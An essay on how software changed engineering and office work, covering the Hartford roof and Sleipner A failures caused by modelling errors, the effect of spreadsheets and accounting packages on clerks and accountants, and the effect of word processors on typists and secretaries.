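Engineers who no longer work through the numbers themselves may accept a wrong answer without noticing. John Robinson, a founder of the engineering analysis association NAFEMS, worried about this in the early 1970s. He saw that mistakes in programs and models were common, and thought a "computer-aided catastrophe" was only a matter of time (NAFEMS, 2016).

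In a software error, the program solves its equations incorrectly, whereas in a modelling error it correctly solves equations that describe the wrong structure or describe the right one too crudely.

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978. About 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. The roof was a three-dimensional frame of steel bars, 300 by 360 feet, and its designers had used computer analysis to confirm that an unusual, money-saving arrangement was safe. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* reports that the computer model saved an estimated $500,000.

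The city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates, found errors in the designer's model of the frame. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) quotes their 1978 report. The model included the main bars but left out the smaller bars meant to brace them. It also applied the roof's weight only at the main joints, although some of it rested on the middle of the bars. The investigators concluded that a fuller model would have let the designer detect the frame's weaknesses.

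The missing bars mattered because a slender bar under compression can buckle, or bow sideways. The design specified braces every 15 feet on the outer bars of the top layer, but the frame effectively braced them only every 30 feet. Doubling the distance between braces would cut the load a bar can carry before it buckles to about a quarter. The investigators calculated that the worst of these bars was overloaded by 852 percent. The roof fell under a load of 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, but it should have been able to carry at least 140.

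Other engineers disputed the exact mechanism. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues concluded that the bars had probably twisted rather than bowed, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld. The designers rejected the Zetlin findings. But both Zetlin and the Loomis firm blamed gross design errors, and nobody in these accounts blamed a fault in the program.

People on the site also had evidence that the analysis was wrong. Once the frame was in position, it sagged twice as far as the analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that panels would not fit because the frame had bent too much, and the project manager told him to deal with the problem or be responsible for delays. Taking the measured sag seriously would have been enough to check the analysis, without a computer or a hand calculation.

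### The Sleipner A platform

The catastrophe Robinson had feared happened on 23 August 1991, in a fjord near Stavanger. Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into the water for a test when a wall cracked. The base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped, but the loss totaled about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Seawater filled the small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, and the wall of one gave way. Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company that had ordered the platform, published its findings two months later. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the designers had divided the base into 23,000 elements, and around the failure, the analysis gave only 53 percent of the correct shear force, which tends to slide one part of a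 wall past the next. Later accounts put the shortfall at 43 to 47 percent.

The design had other faults besides the analysis. The steel reinforcement in the corners was badly arranged, and Statoil's investigators thought the joint would have been wrong even with the correct forces, because it needed a separate analysis. Collins and colleagues found that the design rules also overstated the wall's strength. By those rules, the wall should have withstood the pressure of 120 metres of water, but it failed at about 65 metres. The designers had therefore overestimated its strength by nearly a factor of two, as well as underestimating the force on it by about half.

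Engineers checked the most critical places by hand, but they relied on the software to identify those places. Because it underestimated the forces and overestimated the strength, it did not flag the ends of the tricell walls.

The engineers had used NASTRAN, and the error came mainly from the mesh they gave it. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, reconstructed their choices from internal reports and interviews. The team had reduced the number of elements across the tricell wall from six to four, and some elements were skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle. Their handbook allowed up to 45 degrees. An outside verifier, Veritec, raised concerns about irregular elements. Consultants then reviewed these elements, and the team decided that those in the tricells did not matter.

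Wackers therefore argues that there was "no error". The engineers broke no rule, and the mistake became obvious only after the platform sank. Wackers quotes a Norwegian professor's remark that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong, and the argument is a fair objection to it. But the result was wrong even though the engineers followed the handbook, and Statoil found that the analysis had received few independent evaluations. Some of Wackers's evidence also comes from the designers, including a report they wrote to answer accusations in the liability dispute.

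Collins and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that simple hand calculations can supply most of the important numbers for even a very complex structure. The design of the replacement platform is evidence for this. Correcting the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the new base with methods from the slide-rule era, which they could do only because the profession had not lost them. By the time new computer results were available, engineers had designed the whole base by hand and builders had finished most of it. The platform entered service in 1993.

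### Early-career analysts and better checks

The worry persisted after Sleipner. In NASA's *Finite Element Analyses* (2016), Ivatury Raju, a structures specialist with more than 40 years' experience, warned that many early-career engineers were skilled with the software but did not know enough mechanics to judge its results. He was particularly alarmed when a commenter on a website for researchers asked how an analysis could be wrong if the model looked exactly like the part, the program ran without errors and the results appeared as coloured contours.

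Raju separated meshing, which takes skill with a program, from modelling, which takes an understanding of how a structure responds to loads. An engineer can press a button to fill a part with elements, but needs experience to know where the mesh should be fine. Analysts represent bolts, for example, in several ways, each with its own pitfalls, and Raju thought most analysts were unaware of all of these.

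His warning rests on long experience rather than a count of errors, so it doesn't establish whether younger engineers make more mistakes than earlier generations did. Older engineers made mistakes too, including in the design of the Hartford roof. He proposed that senior engineers work alongside the newcomers, but this may be getting harder. Rob Otani of the engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti told Solomon that senior people struggle to mentor engineers whose tools they never learned themselves.

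Others reply that checking has improved. After Sleipner, Ivar (1997), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, called for software that warns users about likely errors and for more teaching of basic mechanics. NAFEMS publishes benchmark problems that engineers can use to test a program or their own skill. Its *NBC Number 06* (2016) turned the Sleipner wall into such a problem, in which users start with a crude mesh and refine it to improve the result. Hanson describes engineers checking one program against another and using software that prints each step of a calculation so that a person can follow it.

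These checks are good at catching software errors and coarse meshes. They would have helped less with the Hartford roof, because a second program with the same bars missing would have given much the same wrong answer. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to compare the model with the real structure. Hartford normally required an independent review of large private projects, but not of the Civic Center, which the city owned.

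### Who answers for the design

In the United States, a building's structural drawings normally need the seal of a state-licensed professional engineer. By sealing them, the engineer takes responsibility for the design, including calculations done by an assistant or a program. A firm that buys better software therefore still needs an engineer to approve the results. According to Penn State's account of Hartford, courts may hold designers responsible because they are licensed professionals, liable for public safety. Hanson lists dozens of changes in engineers' work since the personal computer arrived, but says this responsibility is the one thing that has stayed the same.

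The law protects the engineer's role more than the number of engineering jobs. It requires somebody qualified to take charge of a design, but a firm can decide how many people help with the calculations. It also does not guarantee that the responsible engineer sees the finished structure. In Hartford, the construction manager called an inspection by a structural engineer a waste of money and refused to hire one. After the collapse, he denied all responsibility. The parties settled out of court six years later for $25 million, about half of what the city had claimed.

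Many engineers work without a personal licence, especially in manufacturing, where most states exempt employees from the requirement. Their employers still face claims if a product fails. In the Sleipner case, Norwegian Contractors and its owner, Aker, paid 340 million kroner to settle claims from insurers and two uninsured owners, and Aker paid another 45 million for the delay, both without admitting liability, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*. The risk of such large claims gives companies good reason to keep engineers who can tell whether a result is plausible, even where no law requires a licensed engineer's seal.

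## What did spreadsheets and accounting software do to bookkeepers and accountants?

Two kinds of program took over the arithmetic in accounts departments. An accounting package does the copying that bookkeepers used to do. Someone enters a sale once, and the program makes every other record that follows from it. A spreadsheet recalculates a budget or an estimate whenever a number in it changes, a task that more often fell to accountants. Popular histories tend to credit the spreadsheet with the effects of both.

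### One sale through the books

Suppose a shop sells a desk on credit for $200 plus 5 percent sales tax. The customer owes the shop $210. The shop has earned $200 of that and owes the other $10 to the state. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as debits and credits with equal totals. Here the debit is $210 to accounts receivable (money that customers owe), and the credits are $200 to sales and $10 to sales tax payable.

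By hand, a bookkeeper had to do the following:

1. Work out the tax and write the invoice.
2. Enter the sale in the journal, a list of transactions in date order, with the debit and both credits.
3. Copy, or "post", each of the three amounts to its own account in the general ledger, and copy the $210 again to the customer's page in a separate ledger.
4. At the end of the month, add up every account and list the totals in a trial balance, with debits in one column and credits in the other.

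If this is the month's only transaction, the trial balance has 210 on one side and 200 and 10 on the other. If the totals differ, somebody made a mistake. A bookkeeper who had copied 210 as 120 would find a difference of 90. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, so bookkeepers who saw such a difference knew to look for a swap. The trial balance could not reveal a sale posted to the wrong customer.

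With an accounting package, a clerk selects the customer and the item. The program looks up the price and the tax rate, prints the invoice and makes all the postings. If it also tracks stock, it removes one desk from the stock records. The trial balance is ready at any time, and it balances because both sides come from the same entry. Copying mistakes disappear, but a mistake in the first entry now carries through to every record the program makes from it. If the clerk marks the desk as exempt from tax, the invoice, the ledger and the tax return are all wrong, and the trial balance doesn't show the mistake because it still balances.

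The clerk's remaining work is to classify each transaction and check the records against bank statements and bills. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* (2026), clerks still assign each cost and item of income to an account and reconcile any differences they find.

The first large companies to computerise this work struggled. Klaas's blog history of accounting software describes a payroll system that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen planned for General Electric in the early 1950s. The consultants expected a computer to pay 10,000 employees in two hours. On the first attempt it had not finished after 40 hours, and the system did not work properly until late 1956.

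Small businesses later got packages such as Peachtree and, from the early 1990s, QuickBooks. Peachtree's founder recalled that its dealers had to explain to customers what a debit was. QuickBooks hid the debits and credits, so a shop owner could do much of the work without a bookkeeper's training. Caroline Olsen, who ran a small business installing Peachtree and teaching clients' staff to use it, lost work when most of her former clients switched to QuickBooks because it was cheaper and easier.

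### Asking "what if?"

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a label, a number or a formula that refers to other cells. Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 cakes a month at $10 each. Ingredients cost $6 a cake, and rent and wages come to $3,000. The monthly profit is 1,000 × (10 − 6) − 3,000 = $1,000.

If the bakery cut its price to $9 and sold 20 percent more cakes, its profit would be 1,200 × (9 − 6) − 3,000 = $600, so the cut would reduce profit. To earn more than before, the bakery would have to sell at least 1,334 cakes, a third more than it does now.

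That is easy enough with a pencil. But an annual plan has a column for each month and another for the year's total. The new price changes four rows (cakes sold, revenue, ingredients and profit), so somebody has to work out 52 new figures. Trying a price of $9.50 next would change all 52 again. In a spreadsheet, the owner only has to change two cells, one for the price and one for the number of cakes, as long as all the formulas refer to them.

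Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant who became VisiCalc's first registered owner, recalled that a single change to a large paper spreadsheet could take a day. According to Goldstein's *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, once the program could make such a change in seconds, clients began asking accountants like Sneider more questions, such as what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money. Clients would have asked only their most important questions if they had to pay for a day of an accountant's time to answer each one.

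Later versions could also work backwards from a target. In *The Power of Spreadsheets*, an article for the American accounting profession's journal, Lacher (1997) describes a feature that finds the increase in sales needed to raise the return on equity by 2 percent. Lacher also suggests that a company's controller, its chief accountant, could set up a planning spreadsheet so that an assistant who barely knew the program could enter the data and print the reports. The spreadsheet could therefore move routine work to assistants while creating new work for accountants.

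### Who welcomed the software

Most of the surviving recollections are enthusiastic. Sneider was "flabbergasted" when he first saw VisiCalc in a computer shop. Doug Burgum, a consultant who later ran an accounting software company, had just spent four hours on calculations when a colleague showed him that VisiCalc could do them in a minute. These recollections come from people who benefited from the change, and clerks who lost their jobs had fewer opportunities to give interviews about it. Direct evidence that accountants of the time feared for their jobs is hard to find.

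Accountants were slow, and perhaps reluctant, to adopt computers. When Roman Kepczyk joined an Arizona accounting firm in 1986, seven years after VisiCalc went on sale, most accountants still used paper pads and adding machines and sent tax returns to outside data processing centres. Kepczyk was the most junior person in the office, but he had used a small computer before, so he got the job of unpacking and setting up the new ones. He became a partner six years later. As late as 1997, Lacher complained that many accountants did not make full use of their spreadsheets.

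Another worry was about judgement, since a plan that recalculates instantly can look more certain than the guesses that went into it. In a 1984 article, the journalist Steven Levy called the spreadsheet a world view as well as a tool, "reality by the numbers". *Episode 606* of the American radio programme *Planet Money* took its theme from that article (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2015).

People outside accounting took up spreadsheets too. Doctors used them for anaesthesia calculations, and bankers used them to test how a merger would turn out under different terms. A casino used one to decide where to put its slot machines. Daniel Bricklin's mother, a school principal, kept track of her students with VisiCalc for a couple of years before she noticed that it could calculate. None of these people are counted as accountants, so counts of accountants leave out much of the new work that spreadsheets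 made possible.

### The 400,000 and the 600,000

*Planet Money* is also the source of the best-known statistic about these tools. The economist Tim Harford repeats it in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, which says the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. Another Harford article, quoted in the blog post *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, gives the period as the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, which would end in about 2014, and includes bookkeepers in the 400,000.

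The data behind these figures are hard to trace. The episode's web page lists no source, and in the shorter broadcast version Goldstein says only that clerks' jobs fell and accountants' jobs rose. Without a source, we also lack important definitions, such as whether "clerks" includes people who only do payroll or billing. Those clerks have separate codes in a World Bank list of the 1990 census occupations.

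Even if both numbers are right, they are weak evidence about cause. The 400,000 is better understood as the net result of spreadsheets, accounting packages, mainframes and everything else that affected clerks over 35 years. Harford writes that programs like VisiCalc and Excel put hundreds of thousands of clerks out of work, but most of a clerk's work was recording transactions, which accounting packages do, and mainframes had already taken over some of it.

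A net fall of 400,000 jobs also does not mean that 400,000 people lost theirs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 85,600 fewer clerk jobs in 2035 than in 2025, or about 8,600 fewer a year. It also expects about 144,100 openings a year over that decade as clerks retire or change occupation. Employers could make the whole cut by leaving a small share of those openings unfilled.

### Comparing the official counts

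The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* (2025) puts accountants' jobs at about 1.6 million in 2024, slightly more than the number of clerks' jobs in 2025. The Bureau also counts full-time employees in both occupations in the household survey that tracks drafters. Data USA, a website that compiles government data, gives a third, broader estimate for accountants in *Accountants & auditors*.

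| Count | Year | Accountants | Accounting clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, all jobs | 2024 | 1,579,800 | |
| Handbook, all jobs | 2025 | | 1,532,400 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2000 | 1,292,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2014 | 1,436,000 | 830,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2019 | 1,683,000 | 657,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2025 | 1,454,000 | 890,000 |
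| Data USA | 2014 | 1,927,000 | |
| Data USA | 2024 | 1,715,000 | |

The first two counts differ far more for clerks than for accountants. The household series excludes self-employed and part-time workers, and many bookkeepers keep the books of several small firms or work a few days a week. Household survey respondents also describe their own jobs, and some bookkeepers may call themselves accountants.

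In the household survey, the number of full-time clerks fell by 282,000 between 2000 and 2014, while the number of full-time accountants rose by 144,000. *Planet Money*'s figures come from a different source, but if they are roughly comparable, about 70 percent of the clerks' losses came after 2000, compared with only about a quarter of the accountants' gains. Most of the clerks' decline therefore seems to have come twenty years or more after VisiCalc, much as the drafters' decline came long after the first CAD systems.

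Sources differ on whether the number of accountants rose or fell over the last ten years. Data USA shows an 11 percent fall between 2014 and 2024, while the household survey shows a 7 percent rise in full-time accountants. Part-time and self-employed accountants could explain the difference only if their number had dropped from about 490,000 to 185,000, which is hard to believe. Sampling error or differences in how each source classifies people are more likely explanations.

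The household figures also reverse after 2019. In one year, the number of full-time accountants dropped by 195,000 and the number of clerks rose by 84,000. The survey adopted a new list of occupations in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic, so some of the change may come from counting the same people under a different occupation.

Fortune (2022) cited a Bloomberg Tax analysis that found 17 percent fewer accountants and auditors in 2021 than in 2019. Employers were still trying to hire, which suggests that software had not made accountants unnecessary. Students were also losing interest in accounting. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22 percent of business graduates in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 to 16 percent. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* raises the possibility that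 time-saving software helped cause the shortage.

### Why did the number of accountants grow?

The simplest explanation is that the whole economy grew. If there were 600,000 more accountants in 2014 than in 1980, their number rose by 45 percent using Data USA's count for 2014, or by 72 percent using the household survey's narrower count. Total American employment has grown by about 60 percent since the early 1980s, though some of that growth came after 2014. A larger economy could therefore explain most of the increase. The bureau expects the number of accountants to depend closely on the health of the economy.

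Accountancy roughly kept pace rather than booming, even though machines had taken over its arithmetic. The number of clerks shrank while there were more and more transactions to record.

Tax and audit law also helped accountants. State-licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) must sign the reports that publicly traded American companies file with the financial regulator. In the essay *Predicting AI job exposure* (2026), technology analyst Evans attributes a one-off surge in CPA hiring to new accounting requirements.

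The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* makes a partial test possible. It covers everyone who works in CPAs' offices, including receptionists. Their number grew from 305,500 in 1987 to 548,000 in 2025, but unevenly:

| Period | Change in employment at CPAs' offices |
|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | +78,000 |
| 2001–2003 | −41,200 |
| 2003–2008 | +59,200 |
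| 2008–2010 | −35,500 |
| 2010–2019 | +93,300 |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, imposed strict new checks on public companies' financial controls. The law probably added to demand for accountants, but employment at CPAs' offices followed the economy more closely. Employment rose faster in the boom of the late 1990s, before the act, than it did after 2003, and it fell again in the next recession. The data series starts too late to compare employment before and after the large federal tax reform of 1986.

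The expansion of finance cannot directly explain much of the increase. Finance and insurance companies employed 8 percent of accountants in 2024, or about 126,000 people. Even if all those jobs were new since 1980, they would make up only about a fifth of the 600,000. Finance may have had a larger indirect effect, because mergers and share sales create accounting work at other companies.

Changes in job titles are harder to rule out. The census adopted a new classification in 1980, and Priebe (1983), in *Detailed Occupation and Years of School Completed by Age*, warns that the 1980 figures are not fully comparable with those for 1970. It therefore makes sense to start the comparison in 1980, but categories kept changing afterwards. The 1980 list in *Census Occupational Codes* has a code for accountants and auditors but no separate one for financial or budget analysts. The figures understate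 the growth in accountants if some people who would have counted as accountants in 1980 later counted as analysts, and overstate it if bookkeepers started calling themselves accountants.

However, relabelling between clerks and accountants does not change their combined number. Accountants gained 600,000 jobs and clerks lost 400,000, so the two occupations together grew by 200,000, or less than 10 percent on either of the bureau's counts. Total employment grew several times as fast, so the two occupations became a much smaller share of the workforce.

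The remaining explanation for the growth is the software itself. Evans argues that when analysis becomes easier, people want much more of it, and of different kinds. A valuation that takes thirty seconds instead of a week is worth doing for many more decisions. Sneider's experience supports this, but, as with engineers, there is no good comparison group that worked without the software. The evidence that the extra analysis kept accountants busy as software took over the arithmetic is stronger than the evidence that it caused the growth.

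The bureau expects employment in the two occupations to keep diverging, with 5 percent more accountants by 2034 and 6 percent fewer clerks by 2035. It attributes the clerks' decline to software, but expects automation to shift accountants towards analysis and advice without reducing demand for them. Early research on AI is consistent with some of this. Murray (2025) reports that accountants who use AI can support more clients, although the business school UNC Kenan-Flagler describes companies hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work. In 2025, the median clerk earned $50,670, almost the same as the median American worker, and the median accountant earned $83,680.

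### Spreadsheet errors

A spreadsheet has no built-in equivalent of the trial balance. If a formula should add up twenty rows but covers only fifteen, the program calculates the wrong total without warning. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made this mistake in an influential paper. Their formula stopped five cells short and left out several countries. A graduate student found the error.

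A formula can also be wrong even when the numbers entered are right. At JP Morgan, a spreadsheet that measured risk divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half as large as it should have been. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades involved, partly because the risks looked smaller than they were. As with the Sleipner platform, the computer did the arithmetic correctly, and people relied on the result.

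Fortune (2013) lists further cases. A faulty cell reference led Utah's education office to underestimate how many students would enrol, which left a $25 million gap in the budget, and two senior finance officials had to resign. The mortgage company Fannie Mae once overstated its profits by $1.3 billion because of a spreadsheet error it made while adopting a new accounting rule. In October 2020, nearly 16,000 English Covid cases temporarily went missing during a data transfer, rather than through a formula error. ICAEW, a British accountants' institute, discusses the incident as a warning about spreadsheets.

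These cases became famous because they were expensive or embarrassing, so they do not show how common errors are. Enron's collapse provided better evidence by giving researchers access to a large number of the company's ordinary working spreadsheets. About a quarter of the workbooks had at least one error, according to Office Watch's *The Tyranny and History of Spreadsheets over 700 years*. But Enron was not a typical company, and the figure does not show how many of the errors affected a decision. There is also no similar count for paper spreadsheets, on which people also made mistakes adding columns.

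Spreadsheets changed who was likely to catch a mistake. A bookkeeper's ledger had to balance every month, and an auditor might examine it later, but a manager who builds a budget alone in a spreadsheet can use it for years without anyone else reading the formulas. By 1997, Excel could draw coloured arrows between a formula and the cells it used, which made checking easier for people who already knew they should do it.

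## What did word processors do to typists and secretaries?

Typists came closer to disappearing than drafters or accounting clerks did. About a million Americans worked as typists in 1970, and about 45,000 do now. Secretaries typed too, but their numbers kept growing through the 1970s as the first word processors arrived. Their long decline as a share of all jobs began later, once managers had their own computers.

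### Typing a page once

A typewriter prints each letter as the typist strikes the key. A typist could cover up one wrong letter and type over it, but adding a sentence meant retyping the text that followed. Suppose someone adds a 60-word paragraph to page 2 of a ten-page report. If each page holds 300 words and the typist works at 50 words a minute, retyping pages 2 to 10 takes about 55 minutes. Somebody then has to proofread those nine pages again, because the typist may have made new mistakes in text that was correct before.

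A word processor stores the text separately from the paper. The typist adds the 60 words in just over a minute, the program moves the later text down, and the printer produces the new pages.

Word processors, like CAD, saved much less time on first drafts, because the operator still had to enter every keystroke, as Hunt and Hunt point out. They saved the most time in offices where authors revised heavily or where the same letter went to many people with small changes.

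Numerous studies found that word processors increased typing speed by 50 to 150 percent (a productivity ratio of 1.5:1 to 2.5:1), according to *Workers Face Office Automation* (1981), a Science for the People article adapted from a report by Working Women, an association of American office workers. Vendors, who had machines to sell, claimed that an office could produce up to 500 percent more documents (6:1). Working Women took its range from coverage of a trade union conference and did not explain how anybody had measured speed. Even careful measurements would have varied widely, because some offices revised much more than others.

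The general-purpose secretary Kleinschrod describes typed and proofread for 19 percent of her week, so she would save only 16 percent of it even if word processors made that work six times as fast, as vendors claimed. A pool typist who typed all day would save 60 percent of the week if typing became just 2.5 times as fast.

### Word processing centres

In the 1970s, a word processor with a screen cost too much to put on every secretary's desk, so companies often gathered the machines in one room, the word processing centre, and employed specialists to run them all day. Authors sent in drafts or recorded dictation and got back finished pages, much as they had from the typing pool.

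IBM's Word Processing Plan called for companies to eliminate the personal secretary. The reasoning resembles a principle that the mathematician Charles Babbage published in 1832 and that Hanauer (1981) applied to the office in *Unionized or Computerized*. An employer who gives one person a whole job must pay a wage that reflects the hardest task in it, even while that person is doing the easiest. Splitting the job lets the employer pay less for the easy parts. A personal secretary typed, kept the diary and dealt with callers, all at a secretary's wage. If the typing went to a centre, the company could pay an operator's wage for it.

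Secretaries and managers both resisted the new systems, which slowed their spread. William Laughlin, a vice president of IBM, told Business Week in 1975 that "people will adapt nicely to office systems if their arms are broken", and that the arm-twisting had begun.

Hanauer, a clerical workers' union activist, objected that operators worked under closer supervision than office workers ever had. The computer could count their keystrokes and errors and record when they left the machine. Operators also complained of eyestrain, headaches and back pain. A union at a legal services office in Boston won secretaries the right to refuse to work on new IBM word processors. Hanauer and Working Women were both trying to organise office workers, so their articles are better evidence of what operators disliked than of how common the worst conditions were.

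In 1982, David Buchanan and David Boddy published a closer study of one employer, a British firm of marine engineering consultants. They compared typists who used word processors with copy typists. The word processor typists had more control over the quality of the finished page, but their work had become less varied, and they had less say over its timing and less contact with the people whose drafts they typed. Buchanan and Boddy attributed these losses mainly to how managers had reorganised the typing service, and much less to the machine itself. Other research in the mid-1980s also found that the effects on clerical workers depended on how each employer introduced the technology.

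Some secretaries who kept a varied job were enthusiastic about word processors. Pat Kennedy, a secretary for 36 years, told The Christian Science Monitor in 1989 that word processing was the biggest change she had seen and that she could now do much more. Ruth Murphy, a secretary with the state of Massachusetts, called the work "really terrific now".

Faster typing barely raised operators' pay. In 1979, clerical workers who used screens earned on average only $7 a week more than conventional typists, and in many cities in the American South and West they earned less. IBM cited a 68 percent rise in secretaries' pay between 1965 and 1975 as a reason to automate, but US consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over the same period, so the average secretary could buy no more in 1975 than in 1965.

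### More secretaries, fewer typists

The typewriter had created most of these jobs. As it spread through American offices in the first half of the twentieth century, the share of jobs held by typists and secretaries grew sixfold, reaching 3 percent by 1950, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*. The typewriter made accurate records and letters cheap to produce, so firms wanted many more of them, and someone had to type every page.

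Hunt and Hunt adjusted the later census counts to a single set of definitions. The last two columns below add up their three occupations and compare the total with all employment:

| Year | Secretaries | Typists | Stenographers | All three | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,006,000 | 61,000 | 429,000 | 1,496,000 | 2.6% |
| 1960 | 1,539,000 | 548,000 | 283,000 | 2,370,000 | 3.7% |
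| 1970 | 2,876,000 | 1,042,000 | 136,000 | 4,054,000 | 5.3% |
| 1980 | 4,058,000 | 800,000 | 92,000 | 4,949,000 | 5.1% |

The 1950 split between the three occupations is an estimate, so the apparent ninefold rise in typists during the 1950s is unreliable. The combined figure is safer to use. The number of stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand, fell throughout the period as managers switched to dictation machines.

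In the 1970s, when companies bought their first word processors with screens, the number of typists fell by 23 percent and the number of secretaries rose by 41 percent. The combined number of typists, secretaries and stenographers grew by 22 percent, slightly less than total employment. These figures fit the calculation based on the secretary's week, but the machines may explain only part of the typists' decline. Even in late 1982, only about a quarter of secretaries had direct access to a word processor, according to a survey that Hunt and Hunt cite. Job titles were also changing. Hunt and Hunt note that a word processing operator who transcribed dictation was doing a stenographer's work, but probably without the title.

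Office work's share of American employment peaked around 1980. Office and administrative support jobs made up 12.7 percent of employment in 1980 and 6.8 percent by 2022, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022) counts these jobs more broadly and puts the peak at about 17 percent, also by 1980. The number of secretaries dipped in the recession of 1981–82 but then grew again for a time, though more slowly than before.

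### Managers start typing

The personal computer put a word processor on the desk of the person composing the letter. That person could always have bought a typewriter, but typing a business letter on one took training. A manager who typed slowly and made a mistake in every other line would have spoiled page after page. On a screen, the same manager could fix each mistake with one more keystroke. Word processors removed much of the need for accuracy, which had been a large part of the typist's skill.

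It also weakened the case for delegating short pieces of writing. At 25 words a minute, a manager needs eight minutes to type a 200-word letter, perhaps twice as long as dictating it and checking the typescript. A 40-word message takes about a minute and a half, hardly longer than dictating and checking it, and the manager doesn't have to wait for a typist. Email later produced many messages of that length.

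Some people remember the change as sudden, but it reached some offices years later than others. In *The case of the disappearing secretary*, the journalist Manthorpe interviewed his mother, a British secretary who went on maternity leave in 1982. When she came back, the bosses were typing for themselves, "seemingly overnight". Her employer leased computers to other businesses, so it was probably well ahead of most. Pat Kennedy's property company in Boston had personal computers in the office by 1989, but all the secretaries still took dictation by hand.

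Concern for status also slowed the change. Times Higher Education's *Different strokes* recalls a generation of men who thought typing their own letters was beneath them, and describes a newly promoted charity executive who dictated his emails to a secretary. By 1997, having a secretary could instead suggest a lack of status. "With voicemail and e-mail, who needs a secretary?" the writer Joel Kotkin asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Fading Traditions*. The article also reported a projection that the number of typists and word processing operators would fall by 33 percent by 2005.

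The United States had 250,000 typists by about 2000, according to Manthorpe's account of the official figures, and now has around 45,000. That is 94 percent below the 1980 census count. The counts come from different surveys, but a change of definition is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. The job of word processing operator, which the new machines had created, also largely disappeared.

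The decline in secretaries is harder to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,785,430 secretaries and administrative assistants in 2023, against about 4.1 million secretaries in the 1980 census. But the 2023 figure excludes the many legal, medical and executive secretaries, so the true fall is much smaller than the difference between the two counts. InQueensland's *Take a memo* (2022) reports that the United States has lost 1.6 million secretarial and administrative posts since 2000, but the article is not reliable, because it puts the number of secretaries in 1960 at 260,000, about a sixth of that year's census count. Share of employment is a clearer measure. Typists, secretaries and administrative assistants together now make up about the same share of American jobs as they did in 1920.

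### Professionals doing clerical work

When a manager types a letter, it takes time that costs more than a typist's. The Georgia Tech economist Peter Sassone tried to measure this cost while studying the financial benefits of new office computers. Newport recounts in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* that Sassone began in 1985 and carried out 20 case studies in departments of five large American corporations. Sassone recorded how much work people did and what level of skill each task required.

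Managers and professionals spent a lot of time on work that lower-paid staff could have done. In one marketing department, senior staff spent more than a day a week preparing charts and graphs for presentations. Bankers at a large commercial bank spent over a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients. One major cause, according to Sassone, was that computers let professionals do administrative tasks themselves, and companies then cut support staff.

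He calculated that a typical office could save over 15 percent of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing fewer professionals and more support staff. In an invented example, eight professionals, each paid $60,000, spend a quarter of their time on clerical work. Together they do six people's worth of professional work and two people's worth of clerical work, for $480,000. Six professionals and two assistants paid $25,000 each could do the same work for $410,000, a saving of nearly 15 percent.

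The example leaves out the time spent explaining a task and checking the result. That hardly matters for a day of drawing charts, but for a two-line email it can exceed the time saved. The savings are also Sassone's calculations from comparisons between departments, and his 20 case studies in five corporations may not represent other employers. Still, his findings raise doubts about how much companies saved by cutting secretarial jobs. A budget lists a secretary's salary but doesn't show how many hours a banker spends on routine letters.

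### From typing to coordination

Secretaries who stayed in the occupation typed less and spent more time scheduling, organising meetings and keeping other people's work on track. In 1996, the British Institute for Employment Studies reported that computers had reduced secretaries' typing but that managers now expected higher quality and accuracy. Many secretaries had begun to work for a team instead of one boss and had to decide whose request came first. Some preferred this to the old subservience, while others found it difficult.

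Some of the old work stopped. When managers had their own secretaries, they could ask for a full record of a meeting, taken down in shorthand. By 1996 a few bullet points were often enough, and a manager might write them. Shared computer files later removed other chores, such as finding every copy of a NASA manual and replacing the pages that had been revised.

Manthorpe argues that other administrative work continued under new job titles, such as human resources, business operations and compliance. This is plausible, but he doesn't count how many of these jobs replaced secretarial ones, and compliance officers do much that secretaries did not.

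The evidence is better on what employers came to want from office staff. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, used 8 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016 to study how new software changed office and administrative support jobs, a group that includes secretaries and many other clerks. They sorted the technology that advertisements asked for into 69 categories, so an advertisement for a secretary who could use Excel would count under spreadsheets. They looked at how an employer's advertisements changed when the employer started asking for new software.

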